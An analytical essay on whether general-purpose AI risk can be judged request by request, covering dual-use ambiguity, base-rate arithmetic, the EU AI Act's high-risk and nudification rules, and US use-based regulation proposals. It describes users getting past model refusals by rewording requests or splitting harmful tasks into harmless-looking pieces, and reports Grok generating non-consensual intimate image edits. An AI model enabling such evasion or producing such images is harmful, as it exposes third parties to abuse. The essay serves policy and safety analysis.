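# Can the risk of a general-purpose AI model be classified one call at a time?

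## What is being classified, and what a single call can show

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of work, such as drafting a letter, correcting a program or explaining a disease. Its maker does not decide in advance what people will use it for, so the use varies from request to request and can't always be determined from the request itself. Suppose a user asks for a persuasive email telling a company's staff that a project deadline is close and that they must open the attached document today. A manager with a late project might send this request, but a thief who plans to attach a file that steals passwords, which is a form of phishing, could send the same words and get the same email.

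The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) use a similar case in *AI safety is not a model property*. They point out that a phishing email is an ordinary email. The harm lies in the attachment or in the web page behind a link. The model that writes the text receives neither, so it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

The problem seldom arose with earlier AI. The Brookings commentary *Effective AI regulation requires understanding general-purpose AI* (2024) compares general-purpose models with a model that helps a lender predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. Nobody would ask the lending model for medical advice or a ranking of coffee shops, so an auditor knows what to test it for. In hiring alone, an employer can use a general-purpose model to screen applications or summarise interview notes, a candidate can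 use it to write a cover letter, and a former boss can use it to write a reference. These uses carry different risks, though the model may be the same.

### Units, and the rules that attach to them

The EU AI Act makes breadth the legal test for a general-purpose model, which must be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" (*Article 3*, European Commission text). Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, contrasts such a model with one that only finds faults in components on a production line (*General-purpose AI models*).

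A risk label for a general-purpose AI model can apply to several things. The smallest is a call, which is one request to a model together with its answer, whether a person or a program sends the request. A session is a connected series of calls in which the model can see what came before, such as one long chat. An account is the customer identity under which calls and sessions take place. It may not correspond to one person, since a person may hold several accounts and a whole office may share one. On the supplier's side, the label can apply to the model, which is the trained network that turns requests into answers, or to the deployed system, which is the product someone builds around a model by adding instructions, tools and filters. One model can be used in thousands of systems. The label can also apply to the company that developed the model.

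The call, session, account, system and model each provide different information about the email. The call contains a text about a deadline. The session might also contain an earlier request for the names of everyone in the finance department, and the account might hold forty similar emails to forty companies. The system might be a tool for internal newsletters. The model alone shows only that it can write the email.

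Regulators choose among the same units. Under use-based regulation, duties depend on what someone uses an AI system for, so an insurer that lets a system decide claims takes on obligations that a novelist using the same system does not. Other rules depend on a property of the model, usually the amount of computation used to train it, or on a property of the company, such as whether it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe these approaches and favour rules aimed at companies for the most advanced AI, partly because legislators cannot foresee the uses. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, favour rules based on use. They argue that a children's story and a legal brief from the same model raise different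 worries, and that about the only things a regulator could measure across both are technical ones, such as model size, which tell little about either worry. If Wang and colleagues are right, somebody has to establish what the use is, and a general-purpose model's use can change from one call to the next.

The word "classify" covers two activities here that are easy to confuse. A legislature classifies when it names a category and attaches duties to it. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 on "the classification of high-risk AI systems", listed in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, use the word in this sense. Companies, officials and lawyers decide what falls into the category, and they can take weeks and ask for documents. Such a category still needs "some way to determine whether a given product falls within" it, as the Institute for Law & AI's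 *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* puts it, or nobody can enforce the rule or comply with it.

Software classifies when it decides whether to answer. A safety classifier is a smaller automated system that labels requests or answers as allowed or blocked, and the main model does something similar when it declines a request. Both must decide while the user waits, using only the text at hand, so a legally sound category can be useless to them. Fraud works as a legal category because a court can establish intent from bank records and witnesses, but the email about the deadline contains no such evidence.

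### Dual use, divided tasks and hidden intent

Help is dual-use if the same knowledge can protect people or harm them, regardless of who asks for it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, gives the example of a question about the tactics of people who prey on children, which could come from a predator or a worried parent. Even careful readers find such material hard to grade. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of prompts that keep the task fixed and change only the apparent purpose, from benign through ambiguous to malicious. They had four students score the harmfulness of one model's answers to 120 prompts. A student's score differed from the others' by an average of about a quarter of a point on the benign and malicious prompts, and by 0.56 points, roughly double, on the dual-use prompts.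 Four computer science undergraduates are a small panel, but they had written guidelines and no time pressure, and a safety classifier does not always have both.

A task may also be too large for one call. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that most of the questions asked by someone who wants to make a biological weapon would concern ordinary bioengineering. Users can also divide a task on purpose, and Anthropic warns its model of people who "split a harmful task in more innocuous-seeming chunks". This problem differs from dual use because every call may be fairly labeled "harmless" while the calls together may still add up to a weapon or a break-in. Within one session the model can look back at earlier calls, but it generally cannot if the user starts a new session or account for each piece. Anyone looking for the pattern then has to gather evidence over many calls.

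Users may also conceal their purpose or lie about it. If everyone told the truth, dual use would be much less of a problem, because the provider could ask what the help was for and act on the reply. But a model typically cannot check the reply, as Anthropic concedes, and a person with something to hide can choose how to word the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, shows that wording can decide whether a model helps. The company's o3 model was given the same technical question about pyrotechnics in two versions, one phrased like an engineering exercise and one slightly more ominous. It answered the first in full and refused the second. Uppaal and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale when they gave twenty models five wordings of each dual-use prompt. In 53% of cases every answer was safe, in 21% none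 was, and in 25% safety changed with the wording. Models wrote the prompts and graded the answers, so the exact shares deserve some caution, but that would not easily account for the instability itself.

Better training may remove that instability, so that a model treats two phrasings of the same question alike. That would be an improvement, but the model would still lack information about who is asking.

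### Rare harm and false alarms

Even if harmful calls differ from harmless ones in their text, and a classifier is good at telling them apart, arithmetic alone still creates a difficulty. The base rate is the share of all calls that are harmful, and a false positive is a harmless call that the classifier labels harmful. The figures that follow are illustrative.

Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 calls, of which 10 are harmful, and its classifier catches 90% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It then flags 9 of the 10 harmful calls and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged calls is harmful. If engineers cut the false-positive rate to 0.1%, the false flags would fall to about 1,000, but still only 9 of about 1,009 flagged calls would be harmful.

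In general, with base rate b, catch rate t and false-positive rate f, the share of flags that are right is

tb / (tb + f(1 − b)).

When b is very small, the result depends mainly on f. For half the flags in this example to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless call in 111,000. A higher catch rate barely helps, because even at 100% there would be 10 true flags alongside the 10,000 false ones.

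A flag from the classifier is still useful evidence. A call picked at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful, while a flagged call has a chance of about 1 in 1,100, some ninety times higher. But a flag is far from proof about any one user, and a provider that treated each one as a finding of guilt would be wrong about 10,000 times for every 9 times it was right.

### What identical words leave undecided

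The email is a harder case because its honest and dishonest versions are identical. Consider everyone who sends exactly that text, and let p be the share of them who mean harm. A classifier that sees only the text can't tell these senders apart. If it flags the text, it catches every thief and blocks every manager, and the share of its flags that are right is exactly p. If it lets the text through, all of them get help. If it flags 30% of cases at random, it catches 30% of the thieves and blocks 30% of the managers, and the share of right flags is still p.

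So the text can reveal no more than p, and no classifier that works from the text alone can do better. Engineers can hope to reduce the error rates in the last example, but they cannot get past this limit by building a better classifier. That takes information besides the text, such as earlier messages in the session or a verified employer, which divides the senders into smaller groups, each with its own p. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to refusals, added such information by pairing each of its questions, including one about how to check someone's academic achievements, with a benign and a malicious backstory that settled the intent the question left open. In ordinary use, the provider gets a backstory only if the user supplies one, and the user may have made it up.

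### Deciding without knowing the intent

None of this stops a provider from making a sensible decision about the call. It does have to be a decision about everyone who sends the text. Let B be the cost of blocking an honest sender, and H the harm that follows, on average, from helping a dishonest one. Answering everybody costs pH per call on average. Blocking everybody costs (1 − p)B. Blocking is therefore the cheaper policy when

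pH > (1 − p)B,

which rearranges to

p > B / (B + H).

If B is 1 and H is 10,000, the threshold is 1 in 10,001. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 people who send a certain text do so for honest reasons, so p is 0.001, about ten times the threshold. The average loss per call is 10 if the provider answers and 0.999 if it blocks. The provider should therefore block, even though it correctly believes that the person who sent this request is almost certainly honest. It doesn't need to find out what that person wanted. A rough idea of who sends such texts and what is at stake is enough for it to defend the decision to any of the senders, including those it has inconvenienced.

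Anthropic asks Claude to reason in much this way. In its constitution, it asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to look for the best response to all of them, since Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". The example given is a question about which household chemicals produce dangerous gas when mixed. Most senders are curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should probably answer. Claude should be more hesitant if the message asks for detailed instructions for making the gas. In the formula, p is higher for that message because a different group of people sends it, and H is higher because the answer would be more useful to those in the group who intend harm.

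The constitution also says that some tasks are dangerous enough to decline even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. Under the rule, declining at one in 1,000 makes sense only if helping a dishonest user does at least 999 times as much damage (H) as turning away an honest one (B). At one in a million, the ratio must be at least 999,999. Anthropic also allows that some tasks are fine to help with even if most of the people asking intend harm, which makes sense only where H is smaller than B.

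Under this rule, whether the classifier's 10,000 false alarms are too many depends on how much harm the provider is trying to prevent. If H is 10,000, blocking every flagged call does about 10,000 units of damage by turning away honest users but prevents 90,000 units of harm, so the provider should block even though false flags far outnumber true ones. If H is 1,000, blocking prevents only 9,000 units of harm, which is less than the damage it does. The break-even value of H is a little above 1,100, or about 111 with the better classifier, the one that wrongly flags 0.1%.

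Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point in a footnote. A request for an intimate image doesn't reveal whether the person shown has consented, so a model can refuse the abusive requests only by refusing them all. Many developers have chosen to do this, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the tradeoff is worthwhile, whereas a refusal to write any email would be hard to justify. The model lacks the information to identify misuse in both cases, and only the consequences of refusing or complying differ. This seems to leave more room for safety decisions in the model than the title of their essay suggests. In a reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe argued more generally that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful.

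The rule's weak point is its inputs. A provider has to estimate p for a text without being able to observe the senders' intent. p also changes, because dishonest users who find one phrasing blocked can switch to one that many honest people use. H can be misused too. Anyone who enters the full cost of a pandemic for each question about growing cells will end up blocking all of biology. H should count only the difference this one answer makes. Anthropic's list of considerations supports this, since it includes how likely harm is at all and whether the information is freely available anyway. A rough estimate is often enough. With H at 10,000, the provider should block whether the share of dishonest senders is one in 100 or one in 5,000. Near the threshold, the decision depends on the estimate, which makes it harder to defend.

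Besides answering in full or refusing, a provider can give part of the help. Yuan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5 to do this and call the method "safe-completion". In training, the reward for each answer is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, so a seriously unsafe answer gets no reward however useful it is, and a safe, general answer to a risky question can get a substantial one. The method mainly assesses the content of the answer and gives much less weight to the user's apparent intent. But if a user announces a plan to do harm, the model should refuse to give even information that the policy otherwise allows. In a comparison of two models that differed only in this part of their training, the safe-completion model gave safer answers to dual-use prompts and did about as well on malicious ones.

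In the rule, a partial answer replaces B and H with smaller numbers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an honest user who gets a partial answer loses 0.3 instead of 1, and that a dishonest user can do harm of 10 with it instead of 10,000. For the text with 999 honest senders in 1,000, the average loss is then about 0.31 per call, against 0.999 for blocking and 10 for a full answer. This result depends on the harm from a partial answer being as low as 10, and Uppaal and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it always is. When models answered a dual-use prompt in general terms but stayed on the topic, the grader judged 58% of the answers unsafe, slightly more than the 52% for direct answers. When the models turned the request into a safer task and helped with that concretely, the figure was 19%. The comparison suggests that leaving out the steps is not enough to make an answer harmless,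 but it doesn't prove that vagueness made the answers less safe, because models may well go vague on exactly the prompts that are hardest to answer safely.

The rule helps least when a user has divided the task, because it needs a value of H for each call. Anthropic suggests that thinking in policies can help here too, and it can if at least one of the pieces is something few honest people ask for. But suppose a project takes fifty calls, each a question that thousands of honest people send every day. Each answer adds little harm, and only a tiny share of the senders are dishonest. A provider that weighs the calls one at a time will find them all below the threshold and answer all fifty.

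## The EU AI Act: classifying by intended purpose

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classifies most AI systems before anyone uses them. The classification depends mainly on what the provider, the company that puts a system on the market, says the system is for. This test doesn't require inspecting calls, so it doesn't matter that a call reveals so little about its sender. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* points out that the idea comes from product safety law. It suits a program sold for one job, but it is harder to apply to a chat assistant sold for almost any job.

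### How a system becomes high-risk

The Act bans a short list of practices and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 6 gives two routes into that class. The first covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or medical device, or is itself the product, if the product needs an outside assessment. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, exam marking and recruitment. The recruitment entry includes systems intended to filter job applications and evaluate candidates.

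Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. A system can therefore be high-risk because of how a brochure describes it, even if the engineers had a different use in mind. Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from human behaviour the provider could expect. The provider of a high-risk system has to plan for such misuse, but misuse doesn't by itself make a system high-risk.

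Under Article 6(3), an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The exception does not apply to systems that profile people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning before it releases the system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, simplified the registration of these systems but kept the documentation requirement.

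Article 25(1)(c) transfers the provider's duties to anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system so that the system becomes high-risk. These duties include managing risks, governing data and keeping technical documentation. The article expressly includes general-purpose systems.

### "Rank these five CVs"

Suppose three people paste five CVs into the same chat assistant and type "rank these five CVs". The first is a student using made-up CVs for a class exercise. The second is a recruiter who does this once. The third works for a firm that ranks its applicants this way every day. The calls may look alike, and the senders don't have to explain what the ranking is for.

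Their legal position depends heavily on documents written by others. The European Commission explains how it reads those documents in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May and still the latest version. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final text by the end of the year. The final text will not be binding either, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

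If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed systems and expects it to set a high bar, because many providers mention recruitment in their marketing.

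Lawyers had disagreed about this before the draft appeared. In the article on intended purpose that CEE Legal Matters republished from the news service MLex, Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance argued that a provider could distinguish between designing a system for a use and merely failing to prevent it. That argument is hard to make under the draft, which also weakens the distinction between intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. Ranking CVs can count as an intended use if the provider says nothing about recruitment, because the use is foreseeable, but it is misuse if the provider properly excludes recruitment.

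On the Commission's reading, an assistant that its maker advertises for any office work is high-risk, and the maker has the provider's duties. This is true even when the student uses it, although nobody will hire or reject the invented applicant. The recruiter's employer and the firm are "deployers", the Act's word for those who use a system professionally. Their duties are lighter and include having a competent person oversee the system and telling applicants about it. The student is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional activity.

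Now suppose the maker has excluded recruitment in every document. The assistant is no longer high-risk on this ground, and the student can use it as before. The firm has given it a high-risk purpose that the maker ruled out, so Article 25(1)(c) probably makes the firm a provider, though it has not changed a line of code. It may also have to manage without much help. As amended, Article 25(2) requires the original provider to share documentation, known failure modes and technical access with the new one, but not if it clearly specified that its system was not to become high-risk. The exclusion that keeps the maker out of the high-risk class can thus also free it from this duty to help a customer that ignores the exclusion. (A separate paragraph requires written agreements with suppliers of components for high-risk systems, but it is hard to see how that would work for an ordinary chat subscription.)

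The recruiter is the hardest case. CEE Legal Matters asks whether one employee who breaks the rules by screening CVs with AI could turn a company into a provider, possibly without the management knowing. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, calls these provisions a "massive time bomb". One answer is that a purpose belongs to a system and one call doesn't change the system, so the recruiter has misused the assistant without changing its purpose. But the firm's daily calls don't change the software either. The answer therefore works only if repeated use becomes a new purpose at some point, and the Act does not say when. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may specify that point.

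Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, who traced the history of several legal definitions of AI, find the same uncertainty in an example from Boine and Rolnick. If a schoolteacher uses a language model to evaluate students, it is unclear whether the teacher or the school then has to carry out the risk management and produce the documentation required of a provider, which few schools could do.

The exceptions in Article 6(3) are unlikely to apply to the recruiter. A ranking of real applicants evaluates them from their personal data, which looks like profiling. It doesn't help that the recruiter makes the final choice. In its account of the draft, the law firm Arthur Cox notes that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, and Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, adds that a recruitment tool may be high-risk if it materially influences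 the decision. A tool that only puts CVs into a common layout is more likely to qualify for an exception. But a chat assistant can do the layout in one call and the ranking in the next, and because the exceptions apply to systems, they can't exempt only the layout call.

The draft's general principles also don't settle what happens if a provider forbids CV screening to everyone except a few large clients, another case that CEE Legal Matters raises. The whole assistant might become high-risk, or the clients' version might count as a separate system. The principles cover how a provider describes its limits but don't require the assistant to refuse to rank CVs, so a careful provider could exclude recruitment in writing and still answer all three calls.

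None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties for Annex III uses such as recruitment will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products will start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. A system already on the market when the duties start is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. That exemption may not last long for a chat assistant if its maker keeps replacing the model inside it.

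### A second track for models

The Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, classified AI by intended purpose. After ChatGPT became popular in late 2022, negotiators had to fit a technology with many shifting purposes into rules written for narrowly defined purposes, as Lenhart and colleagues recount. The European Parliament wanted public disclosures for all general-purpose models. The Council, which represents the member states, worried about Europe's young AI firms and preferred a code of conduct. The compromise added separate duties for these models, with more duties for the most capable. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Act now regulates systems by the risks they pose and models by their capabilities.

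*To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (Engler, 2022) was an early objection to the Council's proposal to place requirements such as risk management on the models themselves. Engler argued that one language model might search legal documents, write advertisements or grade essays, and that its developer, however careful, could not guarantee that it would do all of these well and fairly. He wanted developers to hand the model itself to any company that used it for a high-risk purpose, so that the company could test it and take full responsibility. He admitted that this would not reduce deliberate misuse and might make it slightly worse.

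The final Act covers essay grading and recruitment under its rules for systems. Providers of every general-purpose model have basic duties, such as giving documentation to the companies that build on it and publishing a summary of its training content. Stricter duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that arises from the most advanced capabilities and could affect public health, safety or fundamental rights on a large scale. Providers of these models must test them (including for misuse), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

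Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. That is a hundred times the 10^23 that the Commission uses as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The main advantage of measuring computation is that a developer knows the figure without having to predict how the model will be used. According to Lenhart and colleagues, critics object that better data or design can make a model more capable without more computation, and that misinformation and privacy violations can come from models of any size. The figure is also the same for every call to a model, whether the call comes from the student or from someone planning an attack. A regulator can therefore use it to decide which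 companies should be looking for misuse, but it doesn't help those companies recognise misuse when it happens.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text from July 2025 that providers can follow to show compliance, gives more detail on how a model is used. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Its examples of safeguards include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and giving access to vetted users first. It also expects signatories to monitor a model after release. These measures apply to calls, accounts and the model itself, so a rule based on computation still leads to somebody judging individual requests. The Code leaves much of that judgement to the provider. Commitment 8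 requires the provider to assign responsibility within the company, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides the work into risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

### The ban on "nudification" apps

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X discovered that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would edit other people's photos on request. Many asked it to put women, and in some cases children, in bikinis or transparent clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly. X first restricted the feature to paying subscribers and later said it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing. Biometric Update reported that 61 privacy authorities issued a joint statement in February saying that image generators on social platforms had enabled people to create intimate images without consent.

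The Commission's Omnibus proposal of November 2025 contained no ban on such tools. The Council and the Parliament both added one during the 2026 negotiations, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The new Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

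Consent makes this an extreme case of the problem with single calls. Suppose someone uploads a photo of a woman on a beach and asks for a version without clothes. The edit is lawful if she is an artist's model who has agreed to it, but it is abuse if she is a colleague who knows nothing about it, even though the photo, the instruction and the resulting image can be identical.

The European Union dealt with this by giving providers and deployers different tests. A provider breaks the ban if producing the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose. It also breaks the ban if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome that takes no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that the provider has observed or heard about. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose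 of making such material, so whether it is in breach depends on the individual edit and the reason for it. One abusive image that gets past good safeguards does not by itself put the provider in breach, though it may oblige the provider to improve them.

Grok's abusive images at the turn of the year came before the ban, but they show how it would apply. Grok is a general chatbot, so a regulator would probably struggle to show that making such images was its intended purpose. The other test fits better, because users got the images by typing ordinary requests and others copied them publicly, which made the outcome reproducible and soon foreseeable. The case would then depend on the safeguards. The amending law's recitals, the explanatory part before the articles, mention refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and detection of abuse. Charging for a feature would hardly count as a safeguard,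 since a subscription does not show whether the person in the photo has consented.

X also had more information than the text of a request. When a stranger replied to a photo a woman had posted of herself and told Grok to undress her, the system could detect that the photo came from someone else's account. This made her consent much less likely, though still possible, and a filter could have used that information.

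Even so, the ban might have missed much of what caused the outrage. The recitals limit intimate parts to the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, and they exclude partially nude images that show none of these. An edit that puts a woman in an ordinary bikini therefore seems to fall outside the ban, however humiliating she finds it, while one that puts her in transparent clothing probably falls inside. The limit leaves room for legitimate uses, since a person shopping for swimwear may need the same edit that someone else uses to harass a classmate. The recitals name virtual try-on tools as one such use, and Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, welcomed the planned ban but wanted it to spare legitimate uses.

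Another gap is that a teenager who digitally undresses a classmate's photo at home does not seem to count as a deployer, because the definition excludes purely personal use. The teenager may still break criminal law, which the Omnibus leaves in place, but responsibility under the AI Act falls on the provider.

The safest course for the provider of a general image editor is to refuse every such edit of a real person. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this blanket refusal worthwhile for intimate images, and the law now gives providers a strong financial reason to adopt it. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Consenting adults lose a service, but that seems minor compared with the harm to people who never agreed.

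A provider that wants to offer consensual nude editing needs further safeguards, which, according to the recitals, should allow "the reliable collection and demonstration of consent of the depicted person". For example, the provider might ask that person to confirm through a separate link and a matching selfie. This would add information that the call lacks, but it would make the service somewhat less convenient and less private.

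The largest sites seem to rely on a much weaker safeguard. On the day the ban took effect, Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reported that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main precaution appeared to be a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent. This records only the uploader's claim, and the person in the photo may never have seen the checkbox or pop-up.

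The reporters also tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture, to avoid undressing a real person. None of the sites rejected it because of its content, eight began the edit without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free. The results suggest that the sites do little checking, but they can't prove a violation, because the picture showed no real person whose consent was needed. A site that reliably recognises real people could in principle have accepted it too. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators will need either full access to how the sites process uploads or a legal way to test them with real photos that people have donated for the purpose.

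## American proposals to regulate uses instead of models

The EU's test of intended purpose sorts systems before anyone uses them. One American version of use-based regulation does much less sorting in advance and relies on prosecutors and regulators to act against people who cause harm, whatever tool they used. Perault (2025) makes the case for it in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, on behalf of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Perault points out that no single law governs how engineers build computers, but a person who commits a crime with a computer is still liable. Similarly, the law punishes someone who attacks a neighbour with a hammer but doesn't tell anyone how to make hammers. Lawmakers also left the technical protocols behind websites and email alone and held people responsible for what they did with them.

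Perault argues that rules aimed at models would leave consumers with fewer products to choose from, because a large company can put dozens of lawyers on a complicated compliance regime and a start-up can't. Perault also argues that these rules protect nobody directly, because a duty that depends on the mathematics behind a model doesn't affect whether a fraudster goes to prison. Laws on fraud, civil rights and deceptive trade practices contain no exception for AI. Perault would rather fund their enforcement, for instance by training prosecutors to build cases that involve AI, and would accept new laws that address a demonstrated risk and do more good than harm.

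Andreessen Horowitz invests in the kind of start-ups that Perault wants to spare, so it stands to gain if legislators agree. That is a reason to check the argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Another advantage of the proposal, which Perault doesn't state explicitly, is that a prosecutor investigating a phishing fraud doesn't have to classify the request for the email about the deadline. The attachment, the victim and the bank records already show whether the email came from a thief or a manager.

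Enforcement of this kind has to wait for the harm, however. That may be acceptable for fraud, where a court can order repayment, but not for a pandemic, and the threat of punishment does little to deter an offender whom nobody can find. The hammer comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a hammer's maker is absent when someone swings it, whereas a company that runs a model on its own computers receives every request and produces every answer. The company may not know enough to refuse the right requests, but it has the opportunity to refuse. Ball and Ramakrishnan also note that American law regulates medicines product by product, so the history is less uniform than Perault suggests.

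### Who would assign a call to a tier?

Other proposals sort uses in advance. *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, an early 2026 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, arranges uses in tiers from open-ended chat to hazardous dual-use functions. Someone would have to assign each use to a tier before any harm occurred, and would need evidence for that choice.

The two ends of this scale classify different things. "Open-ended chat" is a kind of product, which the provider can recognise from what it sells, while "hazardous dual-use function" depends on what an answer helps someone do. Suppose someone asks a chat assistant how to keep a cell culture free of contamination. The product belongs in the chat tier, but the answer might belong in the hazardous tier if the culture contains a dangerous virus. Only the provider could move the call to that tier in time, and its only evidence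 is the question.

A tier for decisions about jobs or loans would be much easier to run than the hazardous tier. An employer knows that it is hiring, can document how it uses the assistant, and could lose its business if it lies. In the hazardous tier, the person who knows the purpose may have the most reason to hide it. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI that favours stopping harmful applications, acknowledges a similar problem in the much milder case of fake reviews. Its author does not know how a model could distinguish a real customer who wants help with a review from a spammer.

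### Is safety a property of the model?

Perault says little about why a rule aimed at the model would fail to stop misuse, but Narayanan and Kapoor supply that argument. They start from the premise that a text's harm often depends on facts outside it, as with the phishing email. Similarly, a model can't detect whether the essay a student requests is a homework assignment. On disinformation, they cite research finding that true but misleading content had fifty times the effect of false content on vaccine hesitancy. Even a model that never stated a falsehood could help a propagandist by accurately summarising real news, to which the propagandist could then add misleading context.

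Narayanan and Kapoor's next premise is that the user controls which of these facts the model receives. A thief can ask for the email without mentioning the attachment, and he needs no trick to get around the model's training. Since the model then can't tell misuse from honest use, they conclude that defences against misuse should sit mainly outside the model, where attackers use its output. Against phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

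They allow a few exceptions. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model should refuse to make it. They also include memorised copyrighted text, though this case is less clear because a publisher might ask for a passage from its own book. They originally listed non-consensual intimate images too, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out the problem of consent.

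The premises are convincing for email but less so for biology. Narayanan and Kapoor say that to be sure a model could not assist bioterrorists, a company would have to make it refuse all bioengineering requests. But the company can reduce the risk without being sure of eliminating it, for instance by having the model refuse the few questions that would come up in a bioterrorism project but that ordinary bioengineers seldom ask.

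Cullen O'Keefe's reply of May 2024, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, uses "model property" in a weaker sense, in which safety is a property of the model whenever it makes sense to put a safety measure there. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that for their exceptions, and they say that training models to refuse is not useless. The two sides still disagree about how often a safety measure in the model is worthwhile, which can only be settled separately for each type of misuse.

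### The same argument applied to calls

The premises aren't specific to models. A separate safety classifier that reads the request about the deadline also lacks the attachment, and so would a government inspector who read the same text. If the argument defeats the idea of a safe model, it also defeats a rule that gives every call a risk label based on its use. Advocates of use-based regulation can't easily rely on the first conclusion and ignore the second.

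Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in a footnote that it is easier to decide whether an account with hundreds of requests has broken the rules than to judge "query by query". An analyst may also be able to use a completed attack, such as a social media disinformation campaign that contains a model's text, as evidence of intent. They therefore wanted every company that hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They called retrospective detection "a far easier technical problem" than building safety into the model, but admitted in the same essay that there was no reliable evidence of how well it worked, because developers published so little. Retrospective detection also requires a host, since someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer leaves no account to examine.

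A provider could try to get the missing context when it receives a call. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) notes that safety systems that try this usually infer the context from the request, so an adversary can invent it. The paper proposes checking facts that are harder to fake, such as the user's institution. The provider would then classify the answer by its content and the user by verified facts, instead of relying on the call alone.

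### Use and conduct

Supporters tend to present use-based rules as the lighter option, but Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation argued in 2024 that such rules often have "a far broader regulatory scope" than rules for the technology itself. Ball (2024), in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, replied that this conflates two approaches. In use-level regulation, officials write rules for each use they anticipate, such as AI in classrooms, police departments or insurance companies. Ball favours conduct-level regulation, where fraud is fraud regardless of the technology, and legislators update existing law only where it is too burdensome or AI makes a new crime possible. By this distinction, Perault mostly defends conduct-level regulation.

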